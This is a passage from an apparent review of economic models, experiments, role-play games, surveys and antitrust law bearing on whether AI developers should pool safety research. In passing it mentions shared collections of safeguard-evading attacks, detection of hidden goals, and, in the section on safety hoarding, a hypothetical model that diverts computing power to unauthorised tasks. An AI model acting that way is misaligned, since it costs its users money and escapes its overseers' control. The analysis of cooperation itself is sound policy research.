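This comparison holds β fixed and changes only who decides, but a real pool would also raise β. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) write that spillovers are higher among members of an agreement, and that β = 1 corresponds to perfect communication, as in integrated laboratories. With the numbers above and β = 1, firms that decide jointly do 24 units of research each. Firms that share everything but set their own research budgets do only 8.6 each, because each can rely on the other's results. Their unit cost is 83, slightly higher than the 81 they reached when only a fifth of the research leaked. So a pool that requires developers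 to share their results, without an agreement on who will produce them, could reduce the amount of research available to share.

That calculation assumes a firm has only one research budget. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both joint and private research. In the model, sharing information also helps firms' private research, and joint and private research reinforce each other. Joint research makes up 20% to 80% of the total, and its share rises with spillovers.

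### From production costs to safety

The spillover model concerns production costs, so it applies to safety only by analogy. The analogy works best when an unsafe model costs its user money in proportion to use. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models such a case, in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run a customer chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine. Tsoy assumes that accidents grow in proportion to the amount of text the model processes, so they raise the cost of each unit sold, as expensive materials would. Safety training lowers this cost, with diminishing returns.

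An agency's own safety training benefits only that agency, and competing agencies generally do more of it than would maximise their combined profit. The spillover model gives the same result when β is close to 0. The provider's safety training improves the model for every agency, but the provider may do too little because it can't charge for the full benefit.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the analogy is weaker for them. If an accident at developer A would also ruin developer B, B gains from A's safety research even if B learns nothing from it. A joint decision would then favour more safety research at any level of spillover, unless the research also drew many of B's customers to A.

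In the erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect general, early-stage research to spill over more than work on a specific product. By that reasoning, a discovery about how models learn to deceive would spread widely, while a filter tuned to one company's chatbot would hardly spread. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also predicts substantial spillovers, because AI safety research mostly produces intangible assets such as algorithms, and economists find that these spill over more often than other assets. Exploratory research also has high upfront costs, so companies probably do too little of it. One remedy would be to require AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual insurer they own, which would in effect make them partners in a joint safety research venture. None of these works estimates β for AI safety research, so the model can't yet show whether joint planning would produce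 more of it.

### When the best or the worst effort counts

A developer's reason to contribute also depends on what the others' contributions do to the value of its own. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes three kinds of public good, meaning something that people benefit from whether or not they helped pay for it. Safety work includes all three:

- The sum of efforts counts for a shared collection of attacks that get past safeguards, as long as developers find different ones.
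- The best effort counts for a published method. If three developers publish ways to detect hidden goals in a model, everyone uses the best one and the other two add little.
- The weakest effort counts for protection against a catastrophe that an accident at any one developer could cause.

Published tests are another good that developers can use without paying. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies will produce too few difficult new tests, because regulators, customers and other researchers get much of the benefit. The problem grows as models improve, since useful tests then need harder questions, but the company that pays for a test still gets only a fraction of its value.

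Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, works out who does the work in each case. For a numerical example, suppose the probability of failure is e^(−F), where F is the effort that counts, and each unit of effort costs 1. A developer that decides alone stops when the probability of failure has fallen to 1/v, where v is what avoiding failure is worth to that developer. Varian's conditions then give these results for two developers:

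| Value of avoiding failure, A and B | Effort that counts | Failure when each decides alone | Failure at the best joint choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | Sum or best | 10% | 5% |
| 10 and 10 | Weakest | 10% | 10% |
| 15 and 5 | Sum or best | 7% | 5% |
| 15 and 5 | Weakest | 20% | 10% |

When safety depends on the developers' total effort or on the best single effort, the developer that values safety more does all the work and the other free-rides on that work. The contributor does less than would be best for the two together because it ignores the benefit to the other. The gap grows with more developers. With five that each value safety at 10, the best joint choice would reduce the chance of failure to 2%, but a developer acting alone has no reason to reduce it below 10%.

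Free-riding is much harder when safety depends on the weakest effort, because a developer that does less lowers the result for itself too. Two equal developers can reach the best outcome without any agreement, provided each expects the other to do its part. If each expects the other to do nothing, neither does anything, so this is an assurance game. Varian shows that the problem is solved if one developer acts first and the other can see what it did, because the second will match that effort, up to the level of safety it wants for itself.

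The remaining problem arises when one developer cares less about safety than the rest. In the last row of the table, B stops at a 20% probability of failure and any further effort by A is wasted. Hirshleifer finds that under-provision is generally milder when the weakest effort determines the outcome and more serious when the best effort does. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed the predictions for all three kinds of good in experiments where people contributed in turn. But the finding for the weakest effort depends on the participants being fairly similar, and AI developers may not be.

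Few real cases fit these types exactly, and *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats weakest-link and best-shot goods as the extremes of wider classes. Accident risk is close to the weakest-link extreme. Suppose A has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and B has an independent 10% chance, so the combined risk is 11.8%. If A eliminated its own risk, the total would fall only to 10%, but if A helped B get down to 2%, it would fall to about 4%.

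Developer A can produce a safety method alone, because success depends only on the best single effort, but it can't get the full benefit until developer B uses the method too. B may decline if the method would slow it down or raise its costs.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models this as a bargain between two states developing AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building weapons.

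In each period of the model, each of the two states decides whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery brings everyday benefits, which are larger for a state that has it to itself. Any discovery may also be the breakthrough to transformative AI, which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the other state. Neither state knows how far away this breakthrough is. At the end of each period, the leader can share some of its knowledge with the laggard. Shared knowledge causes no accidents, because the leader has already tried it out.

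Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays constant. If either side breaks the deal, cooperation ends permanently. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

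Whether both sides accept the deal depends on how far apart they are. If the everyday benefits of AI are small, a large enough lead always prevents a race, since a laggard with little chance of winning either accepts the deal or gives up. With larger everyday benefits and high stakes, the lead can be too small or too large for both sides to accept. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At two discoveries both sides accept, and at three or more the leader no longer feels threatened enough to share. When the penalty for losing is reduced from 4 to 1, the leader refuses at any distance. Higher stakes can therefore make this deal easier to reach, up to a point. If everyday benefits are too high, the two sides won't reach a deal at any distance.

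A leader could pay the laggard instead of sharing knowledge, but in some cases that deal fails where sharing knowledge would work. The laggard falls further behind while the payments continue, so the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to remain a threat. In other cases, only payment works.

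The knowledge deal can sometimes hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. For this to work, secret research must be a poor gamble, for instance because accidents are very damaging or the breakthrough is a long way off.

Stafford and Trager compare the bargain with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. States without them objected, and the final treaty promised those states access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine of the about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge other causes, such as the protection some countries receive from nuclear-armed allies. They also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons, so the assistance may have strengthened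 some of the programmes it was meant to prevent.

This bargain differs from pooling safety work because the leader may share any kind of technical knowledge, the laggard gives up its research in return, and neither side chooses how much to spend on safety. Between companies, a promise to stop competing research would also raise the same competition law problems as an agreed pause. The model also measures knowledge in units. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that knowledge is evidence together with a framework for drawing conclusions from it, so one party can't simply hand an amount of it to another. A developer that receives a rival's test results without understanding the tests may learn very little.

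### Could shared safety knowledge increase the danger?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, poses the main objection as a thought experiment in its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. In the scenario, researchers find a fairly cheap way to make many AI systems, though not all, act according to human values, and they tell every relevant company and government. Developers might respond by building more powerful systems sooner, and the method might fail on some of those. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough, and that people also need to plan how to deploy and govern it.

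Developers may respond to a shared safety tool by moving faster, which economists call risk compensation. If the tool halves the danger at any given speed, and danger is proportional to speed, total danger rises only if developers more than double their speed. An increase short of doubling cancels part of the benefit.

Gan calculates the size of this effect in the model of three racing developers. If safety research became 25% more productive and the developers did not speed up, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the developers raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61% in response, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. The starting figures are assumptions, but in this model better safety research clearly lowers the total risk.

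Better safety research can also give developers a reason to slow down. If safety knowledge never grew in Gan's model, delay would only prolong exposure to danger, and developers wouldn't slow down even under a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also find restraint easier when safety advances faster, because they face no danger below the safety threshold. In Gan's model, by contrast, some danger remains at every speed, and a developer that already has better protection gains less from waiting.

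The models also differ on whether laggards add to the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so a laggard that catches up adds none directly. In Gan's model, every developer adds to the danger. When Gan holds the danger from each developer's research fixed, total risk rises with the number of developers in all the cases calculated, which range from one to five developers, even though each developer may do less research.

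If every developer adds risk, sharing safety tools can raise the total by drawing in new developers. Suppose two developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 7.8%. A shared tool halves each developer's risk. If no one else entered the market, the total would fall to about 4%. But suppose the tool also lets in three companies that had stayed out because they couldn't make their models safe enough to sell. Five developers at 2% each have a combined risk of 9.6%, more than the original 7.8%. This can happen only if safety was the newcomers' main obstacle. A free guard model does little for a company that can't afford the chips to train a competitive model.

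A pool could also speed up its members' capability research, because safety and capability research overlap. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single regulated developer. If the extra computing power for safety is diverted from customers and every new capability still arrives on its original date, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Fixing the division of computing power before anyone knows how well safety research will work does little harm, unless that research also advances capabilities. Early safety work reduces the risk more because the knowledge also protects later models, which favours pooling before the most dangerous systems exist.

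*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines the related question of how making resources such as computing power cheaper for developers affects safety. The effect depends on whether performance or safety improves faster with extra computing power. The paper leaves the question of when sharing research insights promotes safety to future work.

A pool could reduce these dangers by choosing whom to help. In the industrial policy model, subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors can be better for safety than subsidising any of them, depending on how the developers' risks combine. Stafford and Trager suggest that an outside party could offer to help whichever developer is safest, and that this threat alone might stop the others from racing unsafely. A pool could similarly admit only developers that keep to agreed safety standards, but it would then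 withhold its tools from the developers most likely to cause an accident.

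## Experiments, role-play exercises and surveys

The models in the last two sections assume that developers calculate what is best for them or copy whoever is doing well, but real people may do neither. Researchers can't randomly assign companies to share their safety work or keep it secret, so they have given students and online volunteers simplified versions of the problem, watched people play the parts of companies and governments, and asked specialists what developers should do.

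### Reaching a shared target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the students kept what they had left. If it held less, they lost that money too, with a probability they knew from the start. To reach the target, they had to give up half of their money on average.

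| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 |

A student who gives a fair share in a successful group keeps €20. In a group where nobody gives anything, a student can expect to keep €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. The groups with a 10% risk therefore had no financial reason to reach the target. The groups with a 90% risk were in something close to an assurance game, since everyone was five times better off in a group that succeeded than in one that gave nothing. Half of these groups still narrowly failed, so their members gave almost as much as success required and then probably lost the rest of their money.

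Among AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be a shared project that is useless until complete, such as a secure facility for testing each other's models. Even if every developer believed in the danger, the project could fail because each hoped another would pay for the last part. If they thought the danger was modest, the project would probably fail.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later experiment of this kind, in which groups did better when participants could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen, even when they came from different cultures. The messages kept cooperative players from giving up when their group had fallen behind, but didn't sway committed free riders. If companies respond similarly, public statements of support for a pool would help keep willing developers in it but wouldn't bring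 in unwilling ones.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's students knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know. They ran four versions of a similar game, each with ten groups of ten people. Players could make non-binding pledges before contributing. In the simplest version, the group had to contribute 150 units to avoid a large loss. In the second, players knew the target but not the exact size of the loss. In the third, the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. The fourth combined both uncertainties.

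When players knew the target, the fear of missing it made cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss changed little, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the target.

Suppose that missing the target costs each of ten players €15, and that each unit costs its contributor €1. If the target is known to be 150 units and the group has 149, the last unit saves its contributor €15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, another unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €1.50 to the group but 15 cents to the person who pays for it. Uncertainty about the target thus turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each player does better by keeping the euro.

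In the same example, if the target lies between 145 and 155, each unit in that range lowers the risk by ten percentage points and is worth €1.50 to its contributor, so contributing makes sense again. In theory, people can cope with uncertainty about the target up to a certain level, beyond which they stop cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in the laboratory in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that participants' behaviour changed sharply around that level. Other experiments found that even an uncertain target produces more cooperation than no target.

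AI developers are probably in the same position as the players who failed to cooperate, because nobody knows at what level of capability a model could cause a catastrophe, or how much safety work would prevent one. This favors pooling test results in particular, since good evidence about when models become dangerous would reduce that uncertainty and might make other kinds of cooperation easier. Warning developers only that a catastrophe would be terrible may help much less, because uncertainty about the size of the loss did not stop the players from cooperating.

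Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence about how uncertainty affects behavior in the game, but they are weaker evidence about companies. The players had equal budgets, and contributing gave no player an advantage over the others, whereas a developer that shares safety work may gain or lose customers.

### An AI race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to the race models. The researchers recruited 338 participants online and put them in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The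 winner received a prize of 100 units, while a single round paid at most 2.4. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen it multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The researchers predicted that people would behave more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

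The rules may explain part of this. A player whose rival always chose Safe needed only one Unsafe round to win. In a nine-round race, one Unsafe round carried a 10% risk of losing everything even in the most dangerous version, a small risk to take for the whole prize instead of half. The stated maximum risk therefore made the game sound more dangerous than it was for a player who rarely chose Unsafe.

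After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was no longer associated with safer play. All of these results are only associations, because a rival's last move may be a response to the player's earlier moves.

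The finding that people match their rivals' behaviour is plausible and agrees with older experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It suggests that the opening months of a pool could matter a great deal, since a developer that holds back early may lead the others to do the same. But the players in the experiment could not share anything, make promises or punish each other. Each player's risks also threatened only that player, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a rival's accident would harm them too.

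### Playing companies and governments

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, includes much of the politics that laboratory games leave out. Teams play the governments of the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would radically transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Its evidence comes from the game's three senior facilitators, who answered a structured set of questions from an outside specialist.

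The facilitators found that the companies generally ended up racing. Players in charge of companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. Cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government imposed it. In the United States this tended to mean a public-private partnership, while nationalisation was easier in China. Even when players had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, they had trouble trusting each other and often deceived each other. Yet the games that ended well almost always required coordination between players with strong reasons to compete.

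Theft was one of the most common events in the games, with players stealing rivals' model parameters or training secrets. Pooling code or parameters in a shared store gives thieves another target, and a company that expects theft has more reason to keep its systems closed.

The facilitators also came to think that companies and states would probably never contribute equally to safety, but that coordinating safety research could still be critical. They believed that a few organisations have both the money and the understanding to add significantly to shared technical safety work. Varian's model predicts something similar for research whose success depends on the best single effort.

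"Usually" and "often" summarise the recollections of three people who ran the games and wrote the paper, so turning these words into probabilities would be a mistake. The rules put at least four players in conditions resembling a race, so unsurprisingly many of them raced. The game is partly meant to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, which may affect how people play and what the facilitators remember. The players also had only a few hours and no shareholders or jobs to lose. The 43 games had the same designers and facilitators, so they are not independent observations of how an AI race might go.

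The games are more useful for finding factors a modeller might leave out. For example, teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, whereas most of the race models have a single winner. American elections disrupted long-term plans, and a new president could undermine earlier work on AI policy. A company deciding whether to join a government-backed pool would also have to consider that risk.

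### What specialists say developers should do

People who work on AI are much more cooperative in surveys than the players were in these games. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society a survey listing 50 possible practices for laboratories trying to build highly general AI, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices, and 98% agreed that laboratories should test models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them.

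On average, respondents supported laboratories sharing information about security threats and incidents with each other, and letting researchers from other laboratories scrutinise powerful models before release. They were less enthusiastic about the scrutiny by rivals. This is to be expected, since a laboratory reveals far less by warning others of an attempted break-in than by giving them access to an unreleased model.

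Respondents who worked at laboratories agreed with the statements more than outsiders did, so resistance to cooperation may not come mainly from laboratory staff. However, the survey asked what laboratories should do, and someone can sincerely want every company to open its models to rivals without wanting their own company to go first. People in a prisoner's dilemma would also say that everyone should cooperate. To learn which game the developers are playing, a survey would have to ask what they would share if most of their rivals shared, and what they would share if none did.

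The experts were also not a random sample, because Schuett and colleagues chose whom to ask and people who care about safety practices were probably more likely to answer. The survey took place in 2023, when models were far less capable and companies had less money at stake.

### Which work is safest to share?

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of technical safety work against the risks they see in cooperation between rivals:

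| Area | Advances capabilities generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

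Verification mechanisms check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. They score well because the two sides can agree in advance what to check and can limit the checks to facts both already know. Similarly, members of the Open Skies Treaty may fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors that record no more detail than the treaty permits.

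Some risk remains, because an inspector who enters a data centre to count its chips may also see how the company protects the building. A partner could also design a checking system with a hidden flaw and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them. Joint development also helps because rivals are more likely to trust a system they helped build. A working system could make developers more willing to cooperate by letting each check that the others are doing what they promised.

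Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident and a list of who should be told about one, score best, partly because rivals can write them without access to each other's systems. The main danger is political, since companies and governments sometimes use standards to favour their own products. A common incident protocol would also remove some of the differences that Longpre and colleagues found between reporting forms.

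Joint evaluation is riskier because a good tester tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its products. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks. Testing whether a model would help with cyberattacks or weapons can also require knowledge that governments keep secret. Tests for false or biased answers mostly don't, so rivals could cooperate on these while keeping the sensitive tests to themselves.

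Shared infrastructure includes computing power and software for running tests. The software often reveals little, and government institutes in Britain and Singapore have already released such tools. Computing power is easier to misuse, because a partner could use chips meant for safety research to train a more capable model. The other partners might soon notice, since they use the same system.

These ratings are the considered judgement of 22 people, not measurements. They all lie between minimal and moderate, so the differences between areas are modest. Bucknall and colleagues also leave out the benefits of cooperating in each area. Someone choosing between a shared protocol and a shared test for biological weapons would need to know those benefits, since the protocol might be safer to share but prevent far fewer accidents.

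Similar concerns suggest a rough division of companies' internal practices by how safely they can be shared. There is probably little danger in telling competitors how to assess risks, arrange outside audits, report incidents, check the backgrounds of staff or prevent any employee from releasing a model alone. The same goes for the general practice of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Companies need to be more careful about sharing detailed methods for evaluating and training models, which may improve capabilities, and information about their cyber defences, which could help hackers. Cybersecurity companies already publish general advice and share the details only with smaller groups.

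Disclosing a practice can harm a company even when it is safe for the public to know about it. For example, rivals learn little about building better models from an incident report, but the report may lead to a lawsuit against the company.

### Safety research that stays inside companies

Developers also regularly decide whether to publish their safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that they may hold back some important work for commercial reasons, which it calls "safety hoarding". The essay draws on public statements and conversations with current and former staff, and identifies how much of its argument is speculation.

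Some of the suggested motives for withholding safety methods are competitive. A company known as the only safe one can attract business customers. If governments tighten their rules, a company that already has the methods to comply can gain market share while its rivals catch up. Some safety methods also make a model more useful, so publishing them improves competitors' products.

Companies would have other motives for withholding research even without rivals. If a company discovers a safety method but decides it is too expensive to use, publishing the method invites the public to ask why the company isn't using it. A paper that describes a serious problem without solving it can also make the company look bad. In these cases the company may object less to telling competitors privately than to telling newspapers, so unpublished research could still enter a closed pool.

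According to the essay, there are also ordinary explanations, which probably account for most unpublished safety work. Writing a good paper takes time that staff could spend on the next model, and many useful improvements seem too small or too dependent on known methods to be worth a paper. Some secrecy is also sensible, because a description of how to get past a released model's safeguards would help criminals, and some research on understanding models could also show how to make them more capable. Papers about misbehaving AI might end up in a future model's training data and encourage the behaviour they describe.

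Current and former OpenAI staff give different accounts of how much of its safety work is published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that most of it was unpublished and that OpenAI should release more. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its work relevant to existential risk does get published, but added that he may be better than average at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to such research on several projects. French-Owen and Gao could both be right, because French-Owen was mostly describing work on everyday risks such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to hijack a model through its inputs.

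Google DeepMind's new rules in 2025 included a six-month delay for papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in the essay. Two researchers at Anthropic told the essay's author that staff were largely free to publish safety work but weighed its usefulness against the effort. One of them had described a policy of publishing safety research even when it hurt the company commercially, but had added that not everything was published.

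A few accounts like these can establish that companies hold back some research and that some employees have felt pressure, but not how much research companies hold back or how often the reason is commercial. Counting published safety papers over time, as the essay proposes, would help a little, but a fall in the count could mean more secrecy or less research.

In the discussion under the essay, a reader who buys AI services objected that customers have little reason to pay for protection from catastrophe, because everybody benefits when a supplier slightly reduces the risk of human extinction, whether or not they are customers. On this view, companies would compete over everyday reliability and have no commercial reason to hoard methods that prevent only catastrophes. The essay's author replied that everyday reliability and catastrophe prevention are hard to separate. A model that diverts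 computing power to unauthorised tasks costs the customer money and may also be an early sign of something much worse. The reader accepted the example, which means that companies could have a commercial reason to hoard the research most worth sharing to reduce catastrophic risk.

Secrecy wastes effort if every company has to make the same discovery, and it leaves outside researchers guessing which problems still need work. But it might also help, because a company that can't copy its rival's methods has to hire its own safety staff, who may then understand the methods better and apply them more carefully.

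The self-driving-car industry offers firmer evidence that companies hoard safety knowledge. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) interviewed people in the industry about why companies are reluctant to share crash data. The interviewees saw safety knowledge as private property that gives their companies an advantage. They also worried that the way a company collects and labels its data would reveal how its software learns. One remarked on how many cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area recording the same things. The pressure to hoard may be stronger there than in AI, because a company must show that its self-driving cars are safe before it can sell rides, so safety work largely decides who reaches the market first.

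Sandhaus and colleagues propose that policymakers divide the knowledge into tiers, so that companies must share what is essential for safety and may keep what gives them an edge in design. This distinction may be fairly easy to make for crash reports, but it would be harder for AI because a method such as RLHF fits both categories.

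## Legal analysis of cooperation between rivals

A developer willing to share safety work with its rivals still has to consider competition law (antitrust law in the United States). The risk of a lawsuit arises mainly when both sides cooperate, because a company that acts alone has made no agreement. In the first example of the two-player game, cooperating was worthwhile for developer A only if it thought B was more than 60% likely to cooperate. If the expected cost of a lawsuit lowers R, the payoff from mutual cooperation, from 10 to 9, that threshold rises to 75%. If it lowers R below 8, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and A does better by not cooperating even if it is certain that B will cooperate.

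### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn some agreements outright, or "per se". According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), these usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output, because such agreements are so likely to harm competition. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason.

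The same promise can fall under either legal test, depending on its context. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* distinguishes a naked restraint, which stands alone, from an ancillary one, which supports a genuine joint project. If two AI developers build a test together and agree not to publish the questions, their agreement keeps the test useful, so a court would probably weigh it along with the project. If they agree only to keep their next models off the market for a year, the restraint is naked because it supports no joint project.

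Companies also risk antitrust suits from parties other than the federal government. Customers who win a case receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials decide not to. Damages claims can far exceed fines. In 2020, the European Commission fined several ethylene buyers €260 million for coordinating how they negotiated prices, and by mid-2026 sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion in damages.

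Applied to the kinds of cooperation that AI developers have discussed, the two tests give roughly this picture:

| Cooperation | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety testing | Rule of reason | Testers learn about unreleased products or launch dates |
| Sharing information about flaws | Rule of reason | Reports include prices, costs or business plans |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason | Large companies write requirements that smaller rivals can't meet |
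| One developer slows down alone | Section 1 doesn't apply, since there is no agreement | Rivals privately promise to follow |
| Developers agree to slow down together | Possibly illegal per se | The agreement is binding and includes penalties |

The first three kinds would probably survive legal scrutiny in most cases, but a cautious company may want more certainty. Felstead points out that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and suggests they may have feared regulators. This is a guess, and the companies might equally have wanted to protect their secrets.

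The legal risk of a coordinated slowdown depends largely on how developers arrange it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, in which a failed test for dangerous capabilities leads other developers to stop similar work. The risk is low if each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. If all of them sign a contract to stop, a court might treat it as a naked limit on output. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company would still have to stop work because another failed a test.

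The cooperation agreements most likely to last also carry the highest legal risk. In the formal models, restraint lasts when companies can see what the others are doing and punish those that cheat. But a developer that agrees to inspections and penalties also creates written evidence of an agreement with its competitors.

In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was ahead of it and to start assisting that project. This promise could run into the same problem. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, and under OpenAI's charter the two would work out the details case by case. Felstead thinks a court might see the result as an agreement to limit output. However, the charter is so vague about when the promise applies that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

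### Safety as a defence for not competing

The main precedent on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided in passing the act that competition produces better results, so an industry could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition was bad for its customers.

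AI developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with them, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who have bought nothing from the companies. But the two cases differ mostly in scale, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

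In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence of a ban on competitive bidding. The ruling is less of a threat to pooling, because the engineers had stopped competing on price and had produced nothing together. Two developers that share a test for dangerous knowledge of biology still compete on price, quality and speed. They can defend the arrangement on grounds that antitrust law accepts, such as cheaper testing or a better product. Customers care about safety to some extent, so a safer model can count as a better one. This defence is weakest where the safety benefit goes almost entirely to people outside the market, as it would for work that prevents only catastrophes.

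### The car makers' research pool

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over how they had pooled safety-related research. The companies had worked together on controlling pollution from cars since the 1950s, and had agreed to license the resulting patents to each other without charge. According to the complaint in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, they had also agreed not to compete in developing or installing pollution controls.

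One of the devices kept fumes from escaping the engine's crankcase. The Justice Department alleged that the companies could have installed it nationwide on their 1962 models but agreed to wait until 1963. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by independent suppliers, and the car makers fitted controls to their 1966 models.

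The companies settled later in 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. They admitted nothing, and no court ruled on the allegations. The decree prohibited them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and closed much of the pool by restricting their exchange of confidential technical information about those controls.

If the allegations were true, the companies' motive is easy to see. Drivers benefit very little from cleaner exhaust from their own car, so they won't pay much for it. A company that developed a working device would mainly have shown regulators what they could require of every company. All four could put off the expense by agreeing that none would go first. In the economic model of research with spillovers, too, firms that decide together sometimes choose to do less research than they would separately.

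European car makers later did something similar. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the agreement. In this case the companies acknowledged taking part.

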